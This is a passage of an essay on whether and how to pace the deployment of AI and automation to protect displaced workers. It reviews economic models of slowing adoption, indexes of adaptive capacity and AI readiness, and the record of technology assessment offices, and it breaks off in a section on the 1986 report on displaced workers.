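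In this model, it can be right to slow deployment but not development. Limiting the number of driverless trucks would protect wages much as the tax does, though the profit from scarce trucks would go to the licence holders unless the government sold the licences. The result does not cover dangerous technologies, because the machines in the model cause harm only by lowering wages.

The tax would be unnecessary if officials could compensate exactly the people who lost out. Lehr and Restrepo assume, with some justification, that officials can't do this. They cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance pays less than one cent for each dollar of labour income that Americans lose to trade.

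Setting a speed this way requires measuring how quickly people leave the affected jobs, how much the technology lowers their wages, and how much they cut their spending. Lehr and Restrepo found no reliable evidence on spending, so they assumed different degrees of borrowing and risk-sharing. This is why their tax on automation ranges from 7 to 16 per cent.

### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) argue that even a government indifferent to inequality should slow automation. Their argument relies on the fact that displaced workers take time to find new work and can borrow very little in the meantime.

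Suppose a former driver earns $25,000 now and expects to earn $60,000 in five years. He might gladly give up two dollars then for one dollar today, but no bank will lend to him against his future income. The haulage firm's shareholders can save and borrow freely, so at an interest rate of 2 per cent they treat a dollar today as worth about $1.10 in five years. The firm uses the shareholders' valuation to decide how fast to automate, and its decision lowers the driver's income in the years when he can't borrow. Slower automation gives him more income early on and smaller gains later, which is the trade he would have made by borrowing if he could.

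In theory, a tax on automation combined with help for job-seekers can make displaced workers better off without leaving anybody else worse off. Beraja and Zorzi then fit a more detailed model to the American economy since 1980, in which the government can use only the tax. The best tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to between 6 and 7 per cent over a decade, and is close to zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to happen instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 per cent in consumption, other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. On balance, society gains 0.20 per cent.

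That is a small gain for a six-year delay, and the estimate has changed a lot. In their October 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated a gain of about 4 per cent, twenty times as much, from slowing automation by at least half. The economic argument was the same in both versions. An authority that had adopted the draft's speed would have had to revise it drastically two years later, even though nothing in the labour market had changed.

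The published figure may be too low for AI. It is based on a technology that took 16 years to spread halfway, and Beraja and Zorzi report that slowing down brings a larger gain when the wage gap between automated and other occupations opens faster than it did in their data. They also considered topping up wages instead of using the tax. Matching the tax's benefit this way would cost about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation, far more in total than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

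This model requires more specific measurements than a jobless rate. An official would need to know how many displaced workers have used up their savings and credit, how steeply their incomes recover and how often they change occupation. If most of them had savings to live on, this reason for slowing down would no longer apply, however many had lost their jobs.

### Crowded retraining

Lehr and Restrepo say that retraining may work less well when many people need it at once. They call this an important reason for gradualism but leave it out of their estimates. Eduardo Levy Yeyati built a model around this effect in *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026). In the model, displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity, and more of them give up and leave the labour force for good as the wait gets longer and more crowded.

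The result depends on crowding. Suppose that each year 20 per cent of those waiting complete their retraining and 5 per cent give up. One worker in five then eventually gives up, whether the technology arrives in two years or in twenty. If a crowd of applicants raises the yearly share who give up to 10 per cent, one in three eventually gives up. A slower rollout prevents people from leaving work only if crowding raises the share who give up.

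Levy Yeyati finds that the best speed is lower than the one the market produces, because no firm takes into account that its layoffs make other laid-off workers wait longer. Better retraining systems raise the best speed. This is about as close as economics has come to a rule for pacing a technology by the measured capacity to retrain people.

A companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), adds workers' ages to the model. Older people complete retraining less often and give up sooner, so a country with an older workforce should automate more slowly than a younger one, even if its training colleges are just as good. Germany or Japan, for example, might need a slower rollout of the same technology.

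The paper's numerical estimates deserve little weight. Its main result is that adoption should be faster when a larger share of displaced workers are young, but its estimate of the best speed falls from 0.28 when 55 per cent are young to 0.263 when 75 per cent are. A speed of 0.28 means that adoption takes about 16 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level. The calibration is illustrative, and the best speed depends on how strongly crowding discourages people.

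Measuring the damage would also be slow. Levy Yeyati counts people as having left the labour force permanently after two years out of it. At the faster of the two speeds he compares, adoption rises from 10% to 90% in about seven years, so a deployment gate based on this statistic would close late.

Adding retraining capacity can also speed up the rollout of AI, according to a working paper by Emadi described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire*. This happens when displaced workers all need the same retraining, few people still do the work by hand, and a small rise in labour costs is enough to make firms automate faster. For example, a haulage firm that keeps losing drivers to a generous training scheme may order self-driving trucks earlier. If any of these conditions is missing, extra capacity works as intended.

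*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) applies the concern about speed to the whole economy. In its model, institutions have time to absorb a spiral of displacement if AI spreads slowly, but are less likely to manage it if AI spreads fast. By contrast, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* finds that young people took up work requiring the newly valuable cognitive skills much more readily than older people did. Such transitions take generations, and extrapolating from their first years gives too pessimistic a forecast. A trigger based on early job losses would also be biased towards pessimism.

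### Learning about harms

A different reason for going slowly is that nobody yet knows how much harm the technology will do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suppose that a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to stop using it. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

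In this model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance and assume that a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. An industry should switch to the new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the size of the loss. In the first year the two chances multiply to half of one per cent, but the loss can be many times a year's output.

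Under these assumptions, adoption should be very slow. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, the safest industries should start adopting it after about 18 years and the last should finish after about 40. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the first industries should start after only about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. So a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread to every industry.

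This odd result comes from the assumption that damage grows with the technology's abilities. In an industry where the harm would be five times the output, each year's net loss is four times the output. Discounted at 4 per cent a year, these losses total about 286 times one year's output at the lower growth rate and 2,000 times at the higher one. Most of the difference arises because the higher rate, 3.8 per cent, is so close to the discount rate, so the 60-year figure should not be taken as a forecast for AI. Where the possible damage is smaller than the output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

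Private firms adopt too early in this model, because they bear only part of the damage, and the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on leaving firms alone. Under this policy, low-risk industries can adopt freely, while high-risk ones must wait until a set date. This is in effect a gate for each industry, but it opens after enough time without a disaster, regardless of society's readiness.

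To set the dates, a regulator would need to know the probability of a disaster, how long it would take to appear, the damage in each industry and the chance that the industry could not go back to working without the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they are very uncertain about these values. They got their 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The ability to go back is easier to check in advance, and it is the only item on the list that institutions can improve. A hospital that keeps enough staff who can work without the AI system can stop using it, so under this model it may adopt sooner.

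Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that society learns just by waiting. In his model, set out in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), people discover AI's harms only by using it, so waiting teaches them nothing, and wider use reveals the harms sooner. Suppose that a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 45 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. On average it does more harm than good, by 0.35 per period. But if society adopts it fully, it learns the truth after one period and can then drop the technology if it is harmful. The second period is then worth 0.55 on average, or about 0.50 if the future counts for slightly less than the present, which outweighs the expected loss of 0.35 in the first.

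This works only if society can reverse the adoption. If it can't, Gans's model favours not adopting at all when the risk is 45 per cent. When the risk is 30 per cent, the model favours adopting more than halfway, but not completely, and then waiting to see what happens.

Gans seems right about learning in the case of job displacement, because laboratory tests can't show whether former truck drivers find decent work. Some self-driving trucks have to be on the road first. But a driver who has given up looking for work at 58 is unlikely to come back if the trucks are withdrawn, so adoption is partly irreversible. Both points favour a first stage large enough to produce reliable figures but small enough that most drivers keep their jobs while the data is collected.

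### The cost of delay

In these models, delay means losing whatever the technology would have produced in the meantime. For a dangerous technology, the calculation also has to include the risks people face while they wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release AI models for anyone to download. It counts a fixed loss for every year of withholding, as well as the harm that accumulates even before release.

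*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates that a one-month pause in development at the start of a period of very rapid AI progress lowers the cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk of catastrophe) by 0.117, or by 0.255 if developers move their computing power into safety research during the pause. A pause is worth less the later it starts, and after about month 16 it does more harm than good. By then the existing model is already dangerous, so each month of pause prolongs people's exposure to it, and less future risk remains for safety research to prevent.

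Cutting research may also gain less time than it appears to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) derives a formula for how long such a cut delays a given capability. For example, if computing power for research doubles every year and the capability is two years away, cutting research to half its planned share would postpone the capability to about 2.8 years from now rather than four, because the growth in computing power makes up most of the difference.

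Some economists would accept very large economic losses from delaying a technology if the delay reduced the risk of extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove even a seemingly negligible extinction risk, especially if the planner cared a great deal about the future. This doesn't support phasing in driverless trucks, because ten more years of human drivers would reduce extinction risk very little, if at all. The benefits to drivers would have to justify that delay.

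### The "adaptive limit"

In the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, an informal argument for pacing appeared on an internet forum. Its author claimed that an economy has an "adaptive limit", a maximum rate at which it can adjust to new technology, and that going faster brings risks and no benefits. The author reasoned that prices, contracts and careers take years to change. Students, for example, spend three to six years at university, and many people change jobs only every five to ten years. The author guessed from such figures that society would need five to ten years to absorb ChatGPT, but GPT-4 had followed it within a few months.

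One proposal would limit growth in the computing power used to train the largest models to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 58 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Under this cap, GPT-4 would have come out in March 2029.

The cap does not follow from the argument. The author describes five to ten years as a rough intuition, and no calculation connects it to 58 per cent. Training computation is also a measure of how models are developed, and a poor guide to how many people lose their jobs to them. Extra speed does bring some benefit, because a programmer can use a better model on the day it comes out, even if the rest of the company takes years to reorganise.

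The most interesting objection from readers was that firms can skip generations of a technology. Poor countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines everywhere, and a company that adopts AI in 2024 can reorganise once, around the best model available, without working through the older ones. Releasing GPT-4 soon after ChatGPT might therefore spare firms the expense of adapting to a weaker tool that they would soon replace.

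Skipping generations of AI models may make sense for a firm but be harder on its employees. If each generation can take over a few more tasks, a firm that adopts every one sheds jobs gradually. A firm that skips two generations may shed the same number at once, and if other firms do the same, the workers who lost their jobs will all be looking for work in the same year.

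## Measuring a society's capacity to adapt

The economists' models require data that officials could collect only after people had lost their jobs, such as how long laid-off drivers take to find work. A government deciding whether to license another 200,000 driverless trucks would want to know beforehand how well truck drivers could adapt. It can't observe this, because most of them have never lost a job to a machine. It can only collect proxy indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for the ability to adapt, and combine them into an index.

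### How to build an index

Suppose an official wants to compare how well three towns could adapt to a wave of redundancies. She first has to define adapting, and decides it means that most laid-off workers find comparable work within a year. For proxies she picks savings, because people with savings can afford to wait for a suitable job, and places on local training courses. One comes in months of household spending and the other in places per 1,000 workers, so she puts both on a scale from 0 for the lowest town to 1 for the highest:

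scaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Finally she gives each indicator a weight and adds them up.

| | Savings, months | Savings, scaled | Training places per 1,000 | Training, scaled | Score with equal weights | Score if savings count for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 6 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Brook | 3 | 0.4 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
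| Carrow | 1 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Brook comes first with equal weights, but Ashby overtakes it when the weight on savings passes 62.5 per cent. The official cannot determine the right weight from the table. She would have to follow people who had lost their jobs and find out how much savings and training had helped them.

Scaling values relative to the towns being compared also causes problems. If a recession halves savings in all three towns, the scaled values and the scores stay the same, although every town is worse off. If a rich fourth town with 16 months of savings joins the comparison, Ashby's score with equal weights drops from 0.50 to 0.17, although nothing has changed in Ashby. A trigger set at 0.4 would therefore not respond to the recession, but would close Ashby's gate when the fourth town joined. Fixed reference points would solve both problems (12 months of savings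 might count as 1, for example), but somebody would have to justify the choice of 12.

### What disaster research found

Researchers who study natural disasters have been building indexes like this for more than twenty years, but they have rarely tested them against actual disasters, despite having many to use. *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten years of publications on social vulnerability indexes. Only eleven of 116 articles compared an index with a natural disaster's actual effects on people or property. Many of the others mapped vulnerability, compared a new index with an established one, or checked that scores stayed stable when the method changed slightly. The last two checks can't show that an index is accurate, because inaccurate indexes can agree with each other and produce stable scores.

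In one of the broader tests, *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of five American indexes with property losses, deaths and federal disaster declarations in the south-eastern states. The indexes varied a good deal in design. The Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) statistically reduces 42 variables to 11 factors, while the Baseline Resilience Index for Communities averages 36 measures in five categories. The Resilience Capacity Index uses only 12 measures and also covers economic shocks such as the closure of a large factory.

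Four of the five indexes explained property damage in the way their designers expected, three explained deaths, and two explained disaster declarations. So they contain some information, but an official who picked one because it tracked damage well could not have relied on it for deaths. In an early check, SoVI's creators had found that the counties they rated more vulnerable had slightly fewer disaster declarations, the opposite of what they expected.

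Rufat and colleagues tested four models of social vulnerability against the effects of Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012, allowing for the depth of the water in each neighbourhood. The models did best at explaining how many people applied for housing aid and did poorly on property loss. But the aid programme was for people who had been refused a disaster loan because they could not afford one, so a simple count of poor households might have tracked the applicants nearly as well. Models that gave their components different weights did better than the established indexes, which suggests that the choice of weights matters in practice.

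Damage and deaths mostly reflect a disaster's initial impact, and they reveal more about coping than about adapting. Gu, Dillard and Gerst of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology came closer to measuring adaptation in *Assessment of community resilience frameworks* by tracking population, employment and life expectancy before and after disasters in 1,716 counties. They found that complex framework designs did not necessarily represent resilience better than simple ones. The usual method of grouping indicators and then adding up the groups also produced links with the outcomes that made little intuitive sense.

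Indexes that rate whole countries seem to do better, at least at making very coarse distinctions. Floods, droughts and storms kill about 15 times as many people per event in countries rated highly vulnerable as in countries with a low vulnerability rating. But national income would probably separate the two groups almost as well. The global indexes also differ from one another in the indicators they use and in how they classify countries (Feldmeyer, Birkmann and colleagues, 2021).

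In *Indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity*, Hinkel (2011) considered six uses that policymakers wanted for such indicators in climate policy: setting emissions targets, identifying vulnerable people and places, raising awareness, allocating adaptation funds, monitoring whether adaptation policies worked, and conducting scientific research. He thought the indicators were suitable only for identifying vulnerable people and places, and only at local scales, where researchers could define the system narrowly and argue from data on past harm. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research likewise warns that indicators chosen for one scale usually can't be transferred to another.

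Using a national index to decide when a rollout may continue would be a kind of monitoring, one of the uses Hinkel rejected. The use he accepted would cover a local index that helps find the towns whose truck drivers would struggle most. If he is right, an index can help an authority decide where a rollout should need approval to continue, but is a poor guide to when to give that approval.

### A framework for countries, tried on Australia

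Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapted the disaster researchers' method to AI. They argue that the danger of a model depends partly on the place where people use it, and that developers who test only the model miss this. Their framework sorts indicators into three categories:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or an unhealthy population.
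- Coping capacity covers such things as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over years, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

This makes adaptive capacity largely a matter of which policies a country has, which is narrower than its ability to adjust. The framework so far covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, but not jobs or schools.

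One suggested use, which comes close to pacing, is for a developer to set a model's safeguards country by country, so that the model refuses more requests where defences are weak. But attackers need not live in the country they attack. A developer that relaxed its safeguards in a well-defended country might be equipping people there to break into hospitals in a badly defended one.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data, and found much of the evidence mixed. The Global Health Security Index, an international assessment of readiness for epidemics, ranked Australia's healthcare capacity fifth in the world. But Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15 per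 cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

Some of the proxies were weak. To estimate the supply of security professionals, the team counted 1.8 million Australian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. That is about one for every 15 Australians, so the great majority can't be security professionals. The team also counted the same perfect score for public risk communication under both coping and adaptive capacity, although the framework is supposed to separate them. High preparedness scores also don't guarantee that a country will cope well. The first Global Health Security Index, in 2019, ranked the United States first, shortly before a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans. One country's experience is not a proper test of an index, but it is a reason to test such indexes against outcomes.

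After collecting all this, Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was prepared enough. They had no definition of adequate preparedness and no comparable figures for other countries, and many of their sources were themselves rankings. They instead listed likely weak points, including medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and government security practices.

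Comparable figures for every country would have been of limited help. A ranking shows which countries are better prepared than others, but even the top country may still not be prepared enough. To find out how much capacity is enough, an official has to start from the demands that people will face. If driverless trucks displace 200,000 drivers a year and the rule requires 60 per cent of them to find comparable work within a year, there must be 120,000 suitable jobs for them. If the trucks arrive twice as fast, there must be 240,000. The adequate level therefore depends on the speed of the rollout as well as on the society, so no fixed score can express it.

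### An index of American workers

The most developed measure for jobs comes from Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations that cover 95.9 per cent of the American workforce. By adaptive capacity they mean workers' ability to get through a change of job with as little harm as possible after losing one. The index has four components:

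- Savings, measured as the median worker's wealth without homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
- Transferable skills, measured by how closely the skills of an occupation match those of other occupations.
- Local density, measured by the number of workers per square mile in the areas where members of the occupation live. Dense areas usually offer a wider choice of jobs.
- Age, measured as the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

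Studies of people who lost their jobs give some support to using age, transferable skills and savings as measures of capacity to adapt. Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable lost 1 to 4 per cent less in earnings. Savings clearly help people keep up their spending while they search, but the evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs is weak.

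The skills component is the most elaborate. For each occupation, Manning and Aguirre average its similarity to all the others, and give more weight to occupations that are large or that the government expects to grow:

transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

Suppose a clerk could move to only two other occupations. The first has 3 million jobs, is expected to shrink by 10 per cent, and has a similarity of 0.8 to the clerk's work. The second has 1 million jobs, is expected to grow by 10 per cent, and has a similarity of 0.4. The clerk's transferability is then (3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 × 1.1) ÷ (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.1), or 0.68. If the first occupation shrank by half instead, transferability would fall only to 0.63, even though 1.5 million jobs in the clerk's best alternative would be gone. If both occupations shrank by half, transferability would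 be 0.70, slightly higher than in the original case, because the formula averages similarity and doesn't count vacancies.

Manning and Aguirre put the four components on one scale by converting each into standard deviations from the average, and they trim extreme values. They then average the components with equal weights and rank the results. A score of 75 means the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 per cent of American workers.

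They compare these scores with an existing estimate of exposure, which is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model of GPT-4's generation could help people do twice as fast. Models of that generation are old by the end of 2026. The estimate also covers only language models, so it doesn't measure how driverless vehicles will affect truck drivers.

The quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI is 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Marketing managers and secretaries have almost the same exposure, at 60 and 59 per cent, but managers score 100 for adaptive capacity and secretaries 14. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a version for the Brookings Institution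 with Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally, also reports that 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women. Most of them are clerks and secretaries.

The index ranks workers against each other, so half of them would be above the median even if everyone's savings halved overnight. Manning and Aguirre found that 71 per cent of highly exposed workers, or 26.5 million people, are in the better-placed half of the workforce and 16 per cent are in the worst-placed quarter. That is useful for deciding whom to help first, but it doesn't show that the other 84 per cent would be all right, because the index has no baseline for how much capacity is enough.

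The figure of 6.1 million is also fragile. Office clerks account for 2.5 million of it, and they score 22 against a cut-off of 25. A change of method that moved them just above the cut-off would reduce the total to 3.6 million. In the abstract of the version for a University of Chicago Press book, Manning and Aguirre give 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce rather than 4.2 per cent. A difference that large would matter a great deal to an authority that used the number of vulnerable workers as its trigger.

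To check the index, Manning and Aguirre rebuilt it with different measures of age and skills and different methods of combining its components. Exposure and adaptive capacity still rose together, and the most vulnerable workers were still mostly clerical. The broad result is steady across these versions, but nobody has yet shown that the scores predict what happens to people who lose their jobs. Researchers could probably test this by calculating the scores for 2007 and checking whether people laid off in the recession that followed fared as the index would have predicted. They could also use data on actual job losses to set the index's weights, which Manning and Aguirre made equal for simplicity and transparency.

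For now, the index seems good enough for Manning and colleagues' purpose of directing help and further research towards the workers who need it most. It is less suited to a pacing rule. They warn that it may be most informative when displacement is isolated, because the evidence behind it comes mainly from local job losses. People would most want a pacing rule if AI affected many related occupations at once, but in that case the number of jobs left might matter more than the workers' own characteristics.

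### Indexes of national readiness

The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* describes 174 countries as of 2023. It averages scores in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The underlying indicators come from eight institutions and include broadband subscriptions, science graduates, tariffs and postal reliability. The IMF scales each indicator from the lowest country's value to the highest, using the formula from the three-town example.

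The four scores have equal weights, but the indicators within them do not. The share of people with social protection, which displaced workers may live on, is one of 11 indicators in its group, so it makes up 1/44 of the index, or about 2 per cent. How well a country's laws adapt to digital business models is one of at most three indicators in its group, so it makes up at least 8 per cent. This indicator, the closest to Ogburn's cultural lag, comes from a survey of perceptions.

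The more serious problem for pacing is that the IMF designed its index to measure readiness to adopt AI. Countries score higher for fast internet, open trade and flexible wages, all of which may help firms adopt AI sooner. Displacement could therefore come early in high-scoring countries, and an authority that let them deploy AI fastest might speed it up where it was already spreading quickly. The index includes retraining and social protection, but a country could do badly on both and still score well overall.

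IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists Singapore at 0.80, Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77, with India 72nd at 0.49. The IMF advises against using the index for ranking, partly because some of it is based on opinion. It also says nobody is yet certain what institutions an economy needs to integrate AI, which makes it hard to know whether the index measures the right things.

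Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index every year. The 2025 edition scores 195 governments on 69 indicators in six areas, which include policy, governance, infrastructure and resilience. A country's average score can hide large differences between these areas. The Philippines came 49th with 57.76 out of 100, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025), but did badly on infrastructure and resilience. Its best score was 84.5 for policy capacity, according to *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (Context.ph, 2026). A government can write a good AI strategy in a year or so, but building resilience takes longer. When an index averages the two, a good strategy raises the overall score straight away, even if resilience hasn't improved.

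The Philippines had risen seven places since the previous edition, but Oxford Insights had changed its method. ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* explains that the index used to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and now measures how far they can harness AI for the public's benefit. Some of the rise may therefore come from the new method, and a rule tied to the index could have sped up a rollout for that reason alone. The two national indexes also disagree about China, which ranks sixth in the Oxford Insights index and 31st in the IMF's. They cover different years and measure different things, so both could be right, but a rule would have to pick one.

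Governments can also decline to take part in surveys. The OECD surveys central governments to measure how well they are prepared to use AI, but its *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States because neither took part.

### Resources, policies and performance

| | Covers | Mostly measures | Date of the data | Test against later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
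| Gandhi and colleagues | Countries (tried on Australia) | Policies and resources, with some performance | A single trial in 2025 | None, as it produced no overall score |
| Manning and Aguirre | 356 US occupations | Workers' resources | Mainly 2022 to 2024 | Studies of the separate components only |
| IMF | 174 countries | Resources, policies and opinions about them | 2023 | None; checked only by another way of combining the data |
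| Oxford Insights | 195 governments | Policies, institutions and infrastructure | Yearly, with a new method in 2025 | Too early for the new method |

Very little of this measures performance under strain. The Australian trial comes closest, with the share of government bodies that met their security requirements and a survey in which two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year. Both results reflect less well on Australia than the rankings beside them. They suggest that an authority would learn more from surprise drills at twenty hospitals than from reading their emergency plans, although drills are expensive and nobody can hold one for mass unemployment.

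Manning and Aguirre's index would also lag behind current conditions. They could recalculate it every year or so, because American statistical agencies keep collecting most of the data, but the figures would still describe workers' savings and ages a year or two earlier, and AI companies release new models every few months. The delay matters more for savings, which a recession can wipe out before the next survey, than for age and skills, which change slowly.

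An authority could measure adaptation directly instead of using proxies, such as by tracking the share of displaced drivers back in comparable work or, in computer security, how quickly organisations repair their software. These measures need no weights and can be compared from year to year, but they are available only after the harm has begun. An index of proxies is available before anyone has lost a job, so an authority might use one to set the size of a rollout's first stage, then use direct measures to decide whether to allow the second.

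## The record of technology assessment offices

A pacing rule needs someone to measure society's capacity to adapt and report the results in time. Governments have done similar work since the 1930s under the name of technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, usually for a legislature. The record of technology assessment offices is the best available evidence on whether a public body can judge a technology early and accurately enough to guide the pace of its deployment.

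### The forecasts of 1937

Inouye and Süsskind (1977) called the US government report *Technological Trends and National Policy* "the first modern technology assessment" in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*. William Ogburn, the sociologist behind the theory of cultural lag, directed the work for a federal planning committee. Time's *Whither Technology?* reported that the report was 450,000 words long and that President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise.

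The committee wanted planners to start studying 13 inventions immediately. They were the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, the fax machine, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb steeply, and "tray agriculture", or growing crops in trays of nutrients. The list was good, since air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber and television all changed American life within a generation. Timing was harder to predict, and the fax machine did not reach most offices until the 1980s. Petrol from coal never became a major fuel in the United States. The report also missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine and the electronic computer, which all came into use within ten years. Missing nuclear energy was excusable, because nuclear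 fission was unknown until the end of 1938.

The cotton picker is the most instructive of the 13 because it displaced workers. Ogburn said it might send surplus farm labourers from the South into northern and western cities. Machines picked hardly any American cotton in 1937 and nearly all of it by about 1970, and in those decades millions of black southerners moved to the cities. Historians disagree about how many of them the machine pushed out and how many left for better wages. The government had been told what might happen and had years to prepare, but no office was responsible for doing so. Congress abolished the committee's successor, the National Resources Planning Board, in 1943.

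Most forecasters of the period did worse. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with later events and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. This is a problem for pacing, because a rule for driverless trucks depends more on predicting what will happen to drivers than on predicting when the trucks will work.

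### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because it was tired of relying on the executive branch for technical advice. One congressman complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by agency experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The founding law required the office to provide "early indications" of technology's good and bad effects. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policies and appointed its director. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. For its last decade the law capped its staff at 143, though the office also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

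Only a congressional committee chair or the board or director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could request an assessment. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the staff first checked whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan, and the board then decided whether to proceed. A team of two to six people typically did the work with the help of an advisory panel, outside contractors and several rounds of external review. The board reviewed every major study before its release.

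Assessments by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took an average of 18 months according to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, and 24 months according to *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), a review by the office's own staff. If a committee had requested a two-year study of GPT-4 at its release in March 2023, the report would have arrived in March 2025, when people were already using the model's successors. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that OTA reports often came out well after Congress had made its decision.

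A pacing office might be faster than the OTA because it would ask the same questions repeatedly. Much of an OTA study went into defining the problem, finding the right experts and satisfying the reviewers. An office that tracked truck drivers' re-employment would have to settle its definitions only once, and could then publish new figures every quarter. When an experienced director already knew something about the subject, the OTA itself produced some good reports quickly, including one on exploring the Moon and Mars.

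The office also had trouble combining early warning with service to Congress. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, including the effects of technology on productivity, inflation and employment. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes this as truer to the original idea but says it neglected service to Congress. Committee chairs wanted help with the bills in front of them. An office that depends on such requests will tend to study a technology after it has become a political problem, which may be too late to pace its deployment.

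Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment credited it with considerable influence. In 1989, when Congress was considering whether Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, should pay for cholesterol screening, the office calculated that this would cost $5 billion and found no proof that it would make elderly people healthier. Congress rejected the legislation. The office's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) also credits it with persuading the government to support teachers as the best way to invest in school computers, and with helping Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation through a single study of climate change. These accounts come from the office's managers and its friends in Congress, so they probably overstate its influence. The screening case is the most convincing because the proposal had plenty of support until the office assessed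 its cost and benefits.

### The 1986 report on displaced workers

The Office of Technology Assessment once studied almost exactly what a pacing rule for jobs would have to measure. In October 1983, ten months after American unemployment peaked at 10.8 per cent, two Senate committees asked the office why workers were losing their jobs and how well the government was helping them. Its report, *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986), came out 28 months later. Unemployment had by then fallen to around 7 per cent, and the report noted that concern about displaced workers had faded too.

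Its main figures came from a Census Bureau survey. Between January 1979 and January 1984, 11.5 million Americans lost jobs because a plant had closed or moved, an employer had abolished their position or shift, or there was too little work. The government's statisticians counted 5.1 million of them as displaced, meaning that they had held the job for at least three years. In January 1984:

- 3.1 million of the displaced had found new jobs.
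- 1.3 million were still unemployed.
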